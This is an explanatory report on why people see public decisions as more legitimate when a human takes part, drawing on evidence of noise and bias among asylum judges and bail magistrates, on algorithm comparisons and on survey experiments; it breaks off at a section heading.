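# Why people judge public decisions more legitimate when a human takes part, although human decisions are noisy and biased

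## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Public authorities decide every day who receives a benefit, who may stay in the country and who waits for trial in jail. Many now use automated systems for some of this work. In studies from law, psychology and political science, citizens tend to rate a public decision as fairer when a human takes part. Yet officials and judges who handle similar cases often disagree, and some of their errors consistently favor one outcome or disadvantage one group.

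Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. An official could read her file and decide, a computer system could decide without anyone at the agency looking at her case, or an official could read both the file and the system's recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. Suppose also that the agency has found that the system makes the smallest errors on its own, and that officials who see its recommendation improve some results and worsen others. The applicant may still want an official to take part, and the law may support her. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) identifies 41 policy documents from around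 the world that prescribe human oversight or give guidance on it.

Three claims make up the puzzle:

1. Human decisions are noisy and biased.
2. People still judge public decisions more legitimate when a human takes part.
3. Adding a human to an automated decision does not reliably repair the system's errors.

Each side of the puzzle has serious support. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) cite disability claims in the United States, where results differ markedly from one official to another, as an example of officials' failings. They argue for automation but accept that automated systems also make errors, especially when they learn from data that already contains human biases. They judge a system by whether it does a given task better than the people who do it now.

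In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that 4,250 participants in Germany tended to judge human decision procedures fairer than automated ones. They also cite studies of traffic control and university admissions in which people preferred the automated procedure, so the preference for human involvement is a tendency with exceptions.

Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, but this doesn't rule out reviewers doing some good. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, the rate was lower but still 44 per cent, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof,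 Kaminski and Price, 2023). The reviewers probably helped, but the whole difference cannot be attributed to them because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Full automation, hybrid decisions and the human in the loop

Full automation means that a system makes the decision and no person takes part in the individual case. A human is in the loop when an automated system contributes to a decision and a person can review, change or make that decision. A hybrid decision is a type of human-in-the-loop decision in which a person considers the system's recommendation and keeps final authority. The official who reads the recommendation on the disability claim makes a hybrid decision. An official who never sees a recommendation, but can stop the system's letter before it goes out, is in the loop without making a hybrid decision.

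None of these definitions requires the human to do the job well. Crootof and her co-authors deliberately left this requirement out of theirs because lawmakers often put people into automated processes without making sure they can do what the law expects of them. Other scholars count a human as in the loop only if the involvement is "meaningful", and Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, likewise hold that effective collaboration needs more than rubber-stamping. The wider definition is more useful for studying attitudes because it includes nominal review, in which a human formally takes part but applies little scrutiny. It therefore leaves open whether citizens care if the review is nominal or meaningful.

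"Fully" automated systems also depend on people, who design them, choose the data and the inputs, frame the question and act on the answer. Crootof and colleagues call this "humans all the way down." Since every system has this kind of human influence, people seem to want something more specific, namely a person taking part at the moment their own case is decided.

### Noise and bias

The terms for human error come from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Bias is average error in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, illustrates both with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. A noisy team's shots are scattered all around the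 target.

The definition includes the word "unwanted" because some disagreement is welcome, such as disagreement among film critics. Disagreement between two officials who apply the same benefit rules for the same agency is unwanted, because the agency is supposed to decide consistently and the applicant has no say in which official handles her file.

A simple equation relates the two kinds of error:

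mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors in a set of judgments. For example, the correct award on a claim might be 100, and five officials working separately on the same file might award 80, 95, 110, 125 and 140.

| Official | Award | Error (award minus 100) | Error squared | Distance from the mean award (110) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
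| A | 80 | −20 | 400 | −30 | 900 |
| B | 95 | −5 | 25 | −15 | 225 |
| C | 110 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 125 | 25 | 625 | 15 | 225 |
| E | 140 | 40 | 1,600 | 30 | 900 |
| Average | 110 | 10 | 550 | 0 | 450 |

The mean award is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. Noise squared, the average squared distance from the mean, is 450. The sum is 550, which equals the average of the squared errors. They are equal because each official's error is the shared bias plus that official's distance from the mean. Squaring this produces a cross term, but the cross terms average to zero because the distances from the mean add up to zero.

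Most of the error in this office is noise. Removing the bias by taking 10 off every award would reduce the mean squared error only from 550 to 450, whereas getting every official to award 110 would reduce it to 100, even with the bias unchanged. A system that awarded 120 every time would have twice the officials' bias but a mean squared error of only 400. The five officials would have a lower error than the system only if its constant error were more than about 23. This arithmetic is a large part of the case for automation, because a system that applies one fixed rule gives the same file the same answer.

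The equation treats an award that is 20 too low as no worse than one that is 20 too high, though a claimant who needs the money would disagree. It can also hide unequal treatment, because an office that underpays one group by 10 and overpays another of the same size by 10 has an average error of zero. "Bias" here has its statistical sense and is not a synonym for social discrimination. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, makes this point about the book's usage. "Discrimination" is the better word for unequal treatment of groups.

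Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer. The figure of 450 depends only on the five awards and their mean, so it would be the same if nobody knew that the correct award was 100. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, and for many public decisions nobody does. Evidence that officials disagree is therefore usually stronger than evidence about which of them is wrong.

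### Who knows that officials are noisy?

Saying that people prefer human involvement although officials' decisions are noisy suggests that people know about the noise. Researchers know about it, but it is much less clear that survey respondents do.

Kahneman came to the subject of noise late. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, he told Nesterak that he had been struck by how much underwriters at an insurance company varied when they judged exactly the same thing, and by how little people knew about it. The company's executives had expected differences of about 10 per cent, but the actual figure was about 55 per cent. This episode is evidence about managers and not the public, but it would be surprising if citizens knew more about the variation inside a benefits office than managers know about the variation inside their own firm. Kahneman and colleagues write that public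 debate rarely recognises noise, though this is their impression and not a survey result.

People are also likely to be unaware of noise because it is a statistical property of many decisions and cannot be found in any one of them. The applicant who is awarded 80 cannot tell from her letter that another official would have awarded 140. By contrast, as Kahneman told Nesterak, people can sometimes recognise bias in a single decision, for instance when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman.

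So some people who prefer a human may be unaware of the evidence that human decisions are noisy and biased, and might change their minds if they saw it.

### Why the claims do not contradict one another

The three claims can all be true. Two concern how well people perform, and the other concerns what citizens believe. They would contradict each other only if citizens judged legitimacy by accuracy alone and knew how accurate each arrangement is. There is clear reason to doubt that citizens know this. Whether legitimacy depends only on accuracy is a philosophical question, and answering it requires a distinction that the word "legitimate" tends to obscure.

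Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should accept the decision. Surveys can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has that right, whatever people believe. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated systems often confuse the two. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is judging the practice itself, not reporting that other people disapprove of it. Public belief is also an unreliable guide to normative legitimacy. For example, Enron and Volkswagen were well regarded until their misconduct came out.

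Many of the experiments ask about procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its outcome. A claimant can lose and still think the agency treated her fairly, or win and think it was luck. Decades of research connect fair procedures with compliance and cooperation, which is why Henning and Langenbach worry that people may resist automated government even where it is more accurate and equitable. A fairness rating is good evidence about perceived legitimacy, but it measures neither perceived nor normative legitimacy.

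On the normative question, Stone and Mittelstadt use an everyday example to separate how well someone uses power from whether they may hold it. You may be a far better investor than your friend, who spends on impulse and likes risky bets, but that does not give you the right to make decisions about your friend's money. Similarly, even if a magistrate sets bail well, that does not explain why this magistrate, and not some passer-by with sound judgment, gets to set it.

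This seems right, but it gives only limited support for keeping human officials. The example shows that deciding correctly more often does not give anyone the right to decide, but not that an agency loses that right when it replaces an official with a system. A legislature could authorise the system, and Stone and Mittelstadt put most hope in some kind of democratic authorisation. They also acknowledge that some theorists tie legitimacy to results, holding that power is legitimate when no feasible alternative would achieve the right ends better. For those theorists, an agency that keeps its noisy officials when a better system is available has a legitimacy problem that public approval would not solve.

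### Four explanations, and two questions to ask of each

There are four possible explanations for why people want a human to take part. The first is that people want accurate decisions, and a human reviewer catches the system's mistakes. The second is that people misjudge both algorithms and officials. They judge algorithms' errors too harshly and are largely unaware of the noise in human decisions. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs as well or better. The third is that a human treats people more fairly as individuals, by listening to what is unusual in a case and showing the applicant respect. The fourth is that people want someone who must answer for the decision, whom they can question and blame.

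The answers about caught mistakes and misjudgment assume that people want accurate decisions, but those about individual treatment and answerability do not. Lawmakers also have aims beyond accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity and taking responsibility. They note that a regulator may want a human involved even if this makes performance somewhat worse.

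An explanation of the preference identifies what causes people to favour human involvement, while a justification gives a good reason to favour it, whether or not anyone has that reason in mind. If people want a human reviewer because they think she will catch the system's errors, but she mostly does not, their belief explains the preference without justifying it. Someone else might favour a human official out of habit, even though a sound argument about responsibility, which he has never considered, would justify his preference.

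The distinction matters in practice because an agency can gain acceptance it hasn't earned. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a hybrid procedure removed the fairness gap even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. The paper uses the term "human-washing" for the danger that a nominal reviewer will make a substantively flawed system look legitimate to the public.

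## How noisy and biased human officials' decisions are

The cleanest way to measure noise is to give the same file to many officials, have them work separately and compare their answers. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit, and the insurance company's underwriters took part in one. Researchers can also give one person the same file twice. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite two results of this kind. Pathologists' first and second assessments of the same biopsies correlated at only 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match, and experts' estimates of how long one software task would take varied by 71 per cent.

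None of these people were making public decisions. An audit on paper also leaves out the hearing, where a judge can watch a witness and ask questions. The best evidence about public officials comes from real cases assigned to them by chance.

### Asylum judges in the same building

Administrators in each United States immigration court assign cases to even out the workload, without regard to the merits, so the assignment is close to random. Each judge should receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims. A large difference in how often two judges grant asylum must therefore come from the judges or from luck, and luck matters less as the number of cases grows.

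*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) studied 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004, comparing judges in the same court on claims from the same country.

| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
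| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |

Chance alone cannot explain gaps this large. If every Los Angeles judge had the same 36 per cent chance of granting any case, the grant rate of a judge with 117 cases would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. The judge with the lowest grant rate, who had 117 cases, was six standard deviations below the average, and the judge with the highest, who had 118, was ten above it.

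The Miami figures also imply a minimum level of disagreement. If two judges received equivalent claims and one granted 5 per cent while the other granted 88 per cent, they would disagree on at least 83 per cent of them. The true figure could be higher, because judges with identical grant rates may grant asylum to different people.

Cases are not assigned to judges perfectly at random. Administrators can correct imbalances by hand, and a case that returns to the court usually goes back to its first judge. Lawyers might also avoid cases before a harsh judge, which would widen the gaps between judges, since applicants with a lawyer won 45.6 per cent of the time and those without one 16.3 per cent. But these factors seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 5 and 88 per cent.

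Asylum officers, who hear many claims before they reach a judge, varied too, though less in some offices than in others. In one regional office, an officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none, while a colleague granted 68 per cent. In another, every officer with at least 50 Ethiopian claims had a grant rate reasonably close to the average of 72 per cent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think training and supervision may explain why some offices are so consistent, which would mean an agency can reduce noise without replacing its officials. They also warn that a judge far from the average isn't necessarily wrong, because the average itself may be wrong.

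The gaps between judges have persisted. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonpartisan research project that publishes individual judges' records, reported that asylum denial rates in New York ranged from 9.5 to 91.6 per cent in 2007. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that, over the six years to August 2025, grant rates ranged from 2.6 to 92.4 per cent in New York and from 4.8 to 97.1 per cent in San Francisco. These comparisons are rougher than the ones in *Refugee Roulette* because they do not hold nationality constant.

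Immigration judges have recently become more likely to deny asylum. They denied 94 per cent of claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Over two fiscal years, 279 judges had resigned or been dismissed, equal to about 38 per cent of the earlier bench. But of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also denied a larger share at the end than at the start. When judges deny nearly every claim, their decisions can differ little, so noise falls. Total error may still rise if many of the denied claims were sound.

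The risk to judges' independence complicates the case for making asylum decisions more consistent. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration scholar whose views appear in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, feared that politicians would respond to disparities between judges by firing outliers, which would severely damage that independence. Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, reports that the judges the Trump administration dismissed on 1 December 2025 had an average asylum grant rate of 85.5 per cent.

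Deciding in panels can partly offset differences between judges. In Swiss asylum appeals, judges' preferences vary strongly with their party. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, found that deciding in groups of three moderates these differences. The effect is only partial because the chair effectively decides alone in 45 per cent of cases.

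### Bail magistrates and the facts that records leave out

Some apparent noise may be a sensible response to facts that researchers cannot see. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem directly, using 22,361 cases in Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond. A personal bond lets a defendant go free on a promise to return to court, with no payment in advance.

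The researchers searched for small decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and past warrants, that reproduced each magistrate's decisions. In about 18 per cent of cases, none of the magistrate's good trees matched the decision. They read the forms for 100 of these cases and traced every one to a form error, a record from outside the county or a detail missing from the data. In one pair of cases, a defendant had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and got a personal bond. The other defendant had punched his wife repeatedly and struck their three-month-old child, and did not get one. The database listed both as the same class of family assault, so a system working from it would have had similar records for the two cases.

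Written reasons can be rationalisations, so the forms do not prove that the missing facts determined all 100 decisions. But the example shows why an official who disagrees with a formula is not necessarily wrong.

The magistrates also disagreed with one another, and unrecorded facts explain this less well. When Manchanda and colleagues matched cases on recorded facts, a single magistrate reached the same result in similar cases about 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent. Unrecorded facts should lower both figures, so the gap between them suggests that the result depends partly on which magistrate hears the case.

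I would not read too much into either percentage alone.

 

The researchers had already removed the cases that fitted no tree, which makes each magistrate look more self-consistent. Of all decisions, 82.5 per cent went against a personal bond. Two magistrates deciding at random at that rate would agree about 71 per cent of the time, so the 55 per cent probably reflects how the study sampled cases or weighted magistrates. The study also used matched cases rather than randomly assigned ones, so it is weaker evidence than the asylum figures.

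### Influences that should not matter

Noise can also come from the circumstances in which an official decides. Fatigue or hunger may have some effect, but the best-known study of this kind is poor evidence of a large one. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted fewer requests as a session wore on and many more after a meal break, which was popularly taken as proof that hungry judges are harsh. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who tend to do worse, often came last before a break. A later simulation showed that scheduling could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will mostly hear cases that end in refusal at that point.

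*When Issue Salience Affects Adjudication* (2023), a study of all Swiss asylum appeal decisions from 2007 to 2015, found that judges decided otherwise similar appeals less favourably when asylum was a more prominent public issue. The effect appeared even among judges with no tie to an anti-immigrant party.

Much of the evidence on sentencing concerns anchoring, in which a number that should carry little or no weight influences the sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, cites evidence of anchoring from both experiments with judges and studies of court records. It also cites evidence that judges sometimes act as if the opposite decision were due after a run of similar ones. The experiments isolate the cause well, but they use short written cases in which nobody goes to prison. The cause is harder to isolate in court records,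 which involve real sentences.

### Judging accuracy when half the outcomes are missing

Asylum data can show that officials disagree but not who was right, because no record shows whether each rejected applicant faced persecution. Bail data allow a partial check, because researchers can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decision determines which outcomes they can see.

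It is tempting to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record. But the judge may have jailed them because of something in the courtroom that the data do not contain. Random assignment offers a way round this. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants by chance:

- The strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss court, a rate of 20 per cent.
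- The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 20 miss court.

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 20 more, those extra 20 account for 8 missed dates, a rate of 40 per cent. That is double the rate under the simple assumption. It is still unknown how many of the 20 defendants whom even the lenient judge jails would have missed their dates. The calculation also assumes that the two judges rank defendants in the same way, which the Harris County results give some reason to doubt.

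The same idea helps to measure discrimination. A lower release rate for Black defendants than for white ones does not by itself show unequal treatment, because the groups could differ in their average risk of missing court or being rearrested. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail in New York City, where court scheduling assigned judges to cases almost at random. In their 2022 paper, they used this to estimate each group's average risk, including defendants held in jail. They then compared how often judges released Black and white defendants of equal risk, and concluded that much of the gap in release rates was discrimination.

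Other evidence of discrimination is more mixed in quality. Coglianese and Lai cite research that found criminal sentences varied systematically with the defendant's race. In Harris County, race was among the 15 most important variables in the models for 12 of the 21 magistrates, but it could have helped predict their decisions because it is correlated with something the data omit.

### Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison with an algorithm

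The most influential comparison between judges and an algorithm, published by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, also used New York bail decisions. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the team trained a machine learning model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed its predictions.

The researchers used differences in leniency between randomly assigned judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they repeated the simulation under a range of assumptions about unseen risk. They also had to account for what economists call omitted payoffs, because a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing another goal, such as keeping a defendant in work. New York law reduced this problem by requiring judges to consider only a narrow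 set of risks, and the results held up when the researchers allowed for concern about defendants' jobs and marriages.

In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The model kept the judges' general policy but dropped much of the variation from case to case,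 so its better results suggest that a good part of that variation was noise.

Later work is less favourable to algorithms. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occur improved the results, but whether replacing all of their decisions did so depended on how one weighs jailing against crime.

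Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score used in American courts. Its recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did when deciding alone, and were needlessly harsh about cash bail. Kleinberg and colleagues studied a more sophisticated model, tested only in simulation, so this finding doesn't refute theirs. An agency that cites their simulation to justify a points score is relying on evidence about a different tool.

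The tools in use also predict only moderately well. One common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a person who does not, when both are chosen at random. A coin toss would score 0.5. Across studies of six pretrial tools, results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

### What a consistent system can get wrong

A consistent system avoids noise but can repeat the same error in every case. In crime prediction, for example, the data come from police and court records, which show arrests and convictions rather than all crimes and depend partly on where the police spend their time. A system trained to predict rearrest will learn those patterns along with any real differences in behaviour. Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem, because age, postcode and criminal record can be correlated with race.

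Fairness has no purely technical definition. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk-assessment tool generally cannot make its high-risk label equally reliable for both groups and also give both the same rates of false alarms and missed offenders. Someone has to choose between these standards, and judges face the same conflict even if they never state it in numbers.

A system may also be designed for the wrong goal. Predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court is close to the legal question in New York bail cases. But a sentencing judge must also consider what punishment the offence deserves, which even a perfect forecast of reoffending could not determine.

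There is little evidence so far on whether language models can avoid some of these limits by reading a whole file, including details that never reach a database. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examining judges found "cardinal errors" of law in answers that could look professional to a non-expert. The models included GPT-4.1, which newer systems have long since overtaken, and an exam does not show whether a model would decide real cases more consistently or accurately than the judges who hear them.

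A model may decide inconsistently if its answer depends on how skilfully each side argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with 20 model configurations as judges.

### Which public decisions the evidence covers

The evidence of noise is strongest for American asylum cases. Cases are assigned to judges by chance, and the gaps between judges are so large, across so many cases, that it is very hard to attribute them to differences in the cases themselves. For bail there is good evidence of noise, discrimination and predictive mistakes, though estimates of the size of the mistakes depend on assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Whether an algorithm would do better depends on the algorithm, and in bail some have done better than judges and some have not.

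Researchers know much less about the officials most citizens deal with. The evidence on disability claims that Coglianese and Lai cite points the same way, but research on benefits, tax and licensing has produced nothing comparable to the asylum and bail studies on this question. The work on risk assessment also comes overwhelmingly from the United States. Someone in Germany who prefers a human to decide a benefit claim may well be choosing a noisy process, but we can't estimate how noisy from the decisions of immigration judges in Miami.

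## What surveys and experiments show about the preference for human involvement

How much people prefer human involvement depends on the alternative. In experiments on public decisions, they usually rate fully automated decisions below human ones. Most of that gap disappears when researchers compare a human deciding alone with a human who receives a system's recommendation. Citizens seem to object more to having no human involved than to the use of a system. There are exceptions, and some of the questions used to measure legitimacy may measure something else.

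### The European Union's budget

For *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany in April 2019 about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart of the spending, but the text describing who decided the budget varied at random. Some participants read that EU politicians decided, as they do now, some that an AI system decided alone, and some that the system proposed a budget and the politicians then passed it.

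Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts, and the researchers measured each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Input legitimacy is about whether citizens have a say. Participants rated statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process."
- Throughput legitimacy is about the process. Participants rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate it was.
- Output legitimacy is about results. Participants judged whether the process could achieve the budget's goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision.

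The table gives the difference between each arrangement and politicians deciding alone, in points on the five-point scale.

| Measure | AI system alone | Politicians passing the system's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Output: achieving the goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Output: accepting the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

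Participants rated the fully automated system as less legitimate than the politicians on every measure, and the hybrid as less legitimate only on input. They rated the AI system's results lower even though every group saw the same budget. Starke and Lünich had expected the opposite, because people often see computers as objective.

These losses are moderate, and even the politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 for input legitimacy. Participants thought they already had little say over the EU budget and would have even less if a system drew it up.

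The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that people judged the hybrid and the politicians equally legitimate. The reported result for throughput legitimacy implies a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the hybrid could have been about a quarter of a point worse than the politicians without the experiment detecting it.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from a research panel, and 59 per cent had a university-level education. More educated people tend to view the EU more favourably, which may have helped the politicians' scores. Some participants also seem not to have taken full automation literally. Those who had read that the AI system decided alone still rated the size of the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5 on average. If they imagined that politicians were involved, the experiment may understate how much people dislike a decision made without humans.

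### Choosing sites for wind turbines

A later German experiment compares human and hybrid decisions more precisely. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, surveyed 1,205 people in the summer of 2022, using quotas to match the population in age, gender and education. The decision was where to build wind turbines. In the hybrid version, an AI system proposed sites using technical and geographical data and information about local acceptance. In the human version, a council of citizens proposed them. A regional authority gave the final approval in both versions.

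The human version scored 0.23 points higher on input legitimacy, but the two versions did not differ significantly in the fairness of the process, the expected results or acceptance of the decision. The estimated difference in fairness was 0.01 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11), so using AI is unlikely to have lowered the fairness rating by much more than a tenth of a point in this case. This null result is therefore far more informative than the one on the EU budget.

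The input result is harder to interpret because the two versions differed in more than the use of AI. A citizens' council lets people take part directly, whereas the AI system only processed data about them. German planners also do not routinely use such councils, and Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared the hybrid with ordinary planning by officials.

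Even so, the hybrid's weakness in both German experiments was in citizens' sense of having a say. This fits the worry about technocracy that Lünich and colleagues take from Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), which arises when people see AI as displacing their elected politicians. A human who approves the system's proposal may reassure people about the process without giving them any more influence over it.

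Half of the participants also read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, describing energy as a weapon. The researchers wanted to know whether a security threat would make people more willing to accept AI or more anxious to have a responsible human in charge. The quotation had no significant effect in either direction. But Russia had invaded Ukraine only months earlier, so people who did not see the quotation may already have been thinking about energy security.

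### A wrongly refused unemployment claim

Budgets and wind turbines affect whole populations, whereas a decision on a disability benefit is about the applicant herself. The large experiment closest to her situation comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave a representative sample of 5,000 Americans two short cases and randomly varied whether an AI algorithm or humans made each decision.

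In the first case, a private employer rejected a well-qualified job applicant. Of the people who read that an algorithm had assessed the applicant, 65.3 per cent called the process unfair, compared with 23.4 per cent of those who read that human-resources staff had done so. The second case was a public decision, in which a state agency flagged an eligible applicant's unemployment claim as potentially fraudulent and refused it. The process was called unfair by 70 per cent when an algorithm handled the claim and by 41.5 per cent when a human did.

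Part of the gap in the benefits case came from the order of the cases. Everyone read the hiring case first, and people who had seen an algorithm reject a job applicant judged the algorithm in the benefits case more harshly. Among those who had seen humans make the hiring decision, about 65 per cent called the algorithm's refusal of benefits unfair, compared with 40 per cent for the human refusal. This gap of 25 percentage points is still large for an experiment that changed only a few phrases.

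Most people did not call the human process unfair, even though it had plainly reached the wrong result. They may have judged the process separately from the outcome, or made allowances for human error that they did not make for an algorithm.

The answers to more specific questions suggest why people objected to the algorithm. In the benefits case, 72 per cent thought the algorithm's process might make too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56 per cent for the human process. Sixty per cent thought the algorithm's process was not transparent, compared with 46 per cent for the human one. For bias against particular groups, the figures were 47 and 44 per cent, a difference too small to be significant.

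Later in the survey, Treyger and colleagues asked directly whether humans or AI make better decisions. Among people who gave an opinion, most thought humans were more accurate, but most also thought AI was less biased. Many Americans therefore already suspect human decision-makers of bias and still expect them to be right more often.

The experiment is strong evidence that people dislike full automation when a decision ends badly for the applicant. Both of its cases ended that way, so it cannot show how people judge an algorithm that approves a claim. It also had no hybrid version, so it does not show whether people would have objected less if an official had reviewed the algorithm's output.

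### Where the preference shrinks or disappears

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people seem to have cared much more about who got a vaccine first than about who decided the order. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2022) surveyed 1,602 people in Germany in March and April 2021, when vaccines were still scarce. Participants read that a computer system or the country's standing commission on vaccination had put either teachers or prisoners near the front of the queue. They then rated whether they accepted, agreed with, were satisfied with and recognised the decision.

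Putting prisoners ahead of teachers lowered the rating by 0.66 of a point on a five-point scale. The choice of decision-maker made almost no difference. In the model, a plan that favoured teachers had a baseline rating of 3.39 when the commission decided and 3.36 when the computer system did. The study mainly examined whether trust softened the reaction to an unpopular decision, and it was not designed to test this small gap precisely. But any preference for the commission was clearly much weaker than the preference for teachers over prisoners.

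This happened even though Germans had recent reasons to doubt such systems. In early 2021, a Bavarian system that booked appointments by age assigned younger people in the priority group a random age between 80 and 100. Many of them ranked ahead of actual 80-year-olds, so few 80-year-olds got an appointment. Lünich and Kieslich do not report how many of their participants had heard about this.

One possible reason for the weak preference is that ranking people for a vaccine looks like a calculation. Research that Lünich and Kieslich review found that people trust algorithms more with tasks that seem computational, require no emotional skill and have limited consequences. Similarly, a 2020 Japanese study found that people trusted government chatbots more with questions about sorting waste than with questions about parental support.

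But a mechanical task can have very serious consequences, as the vaccine queue did, and the evidence on high-stakes decisions is mixed. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that people saw automated decisions as fairer than human ones in high-impact health and justice cases, but Nagtegaal (2021) found that people considered human decisions fairer when the decision was complex. Both findings can hold if people's views depend on how much judgment they think a case requires, rather than on how serious its consequences are. That would also explain the vaccine result, though none of these studies varied judgment and stakes separately in public decisions.

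### Why 43 people cannot settle the question

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) tried to vary both the stakes and the human's role. In the study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card, a low-stakes task, and to apply for social housing, a high-stakes one. The kiosk appeared to work by itself, but a hidden researcher operated it (a "Wizard-of-Oz" study). Each participant dealt with one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human who received the AI's advice. The researchers found no significant differences in the participants' ratings.

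With so few people, this says very little about whether the preference exists. Three arrangements leave about 14 people in each. Suppose the true gap between two of them was 0.35 of a point, the size of the fairness penalty in the EU budget experiment, and that people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the measured difference would then be

√(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.38

which is larger than the gap itself. A study of this size would detect such a gap only about one time in seven. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would need nearly 130 people in each group.

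The interviews were more revealing. Participants valued human involvement but said it had to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted to talk to someone before the decision, so that it would take account of their circumstances, and again afterwards if they needed to appeal. Interviews are good for finding out people's reasons, but 43 of them cannot show how common those reasons are. People may also say they value human contact when a researcher raises the subject, yet choose the quicker machine when they only need a new identity card. Aljuneidi and colleagues found this tension between wanting efficiency and wanting human control.

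### Opinion surveys, countries and trust in government

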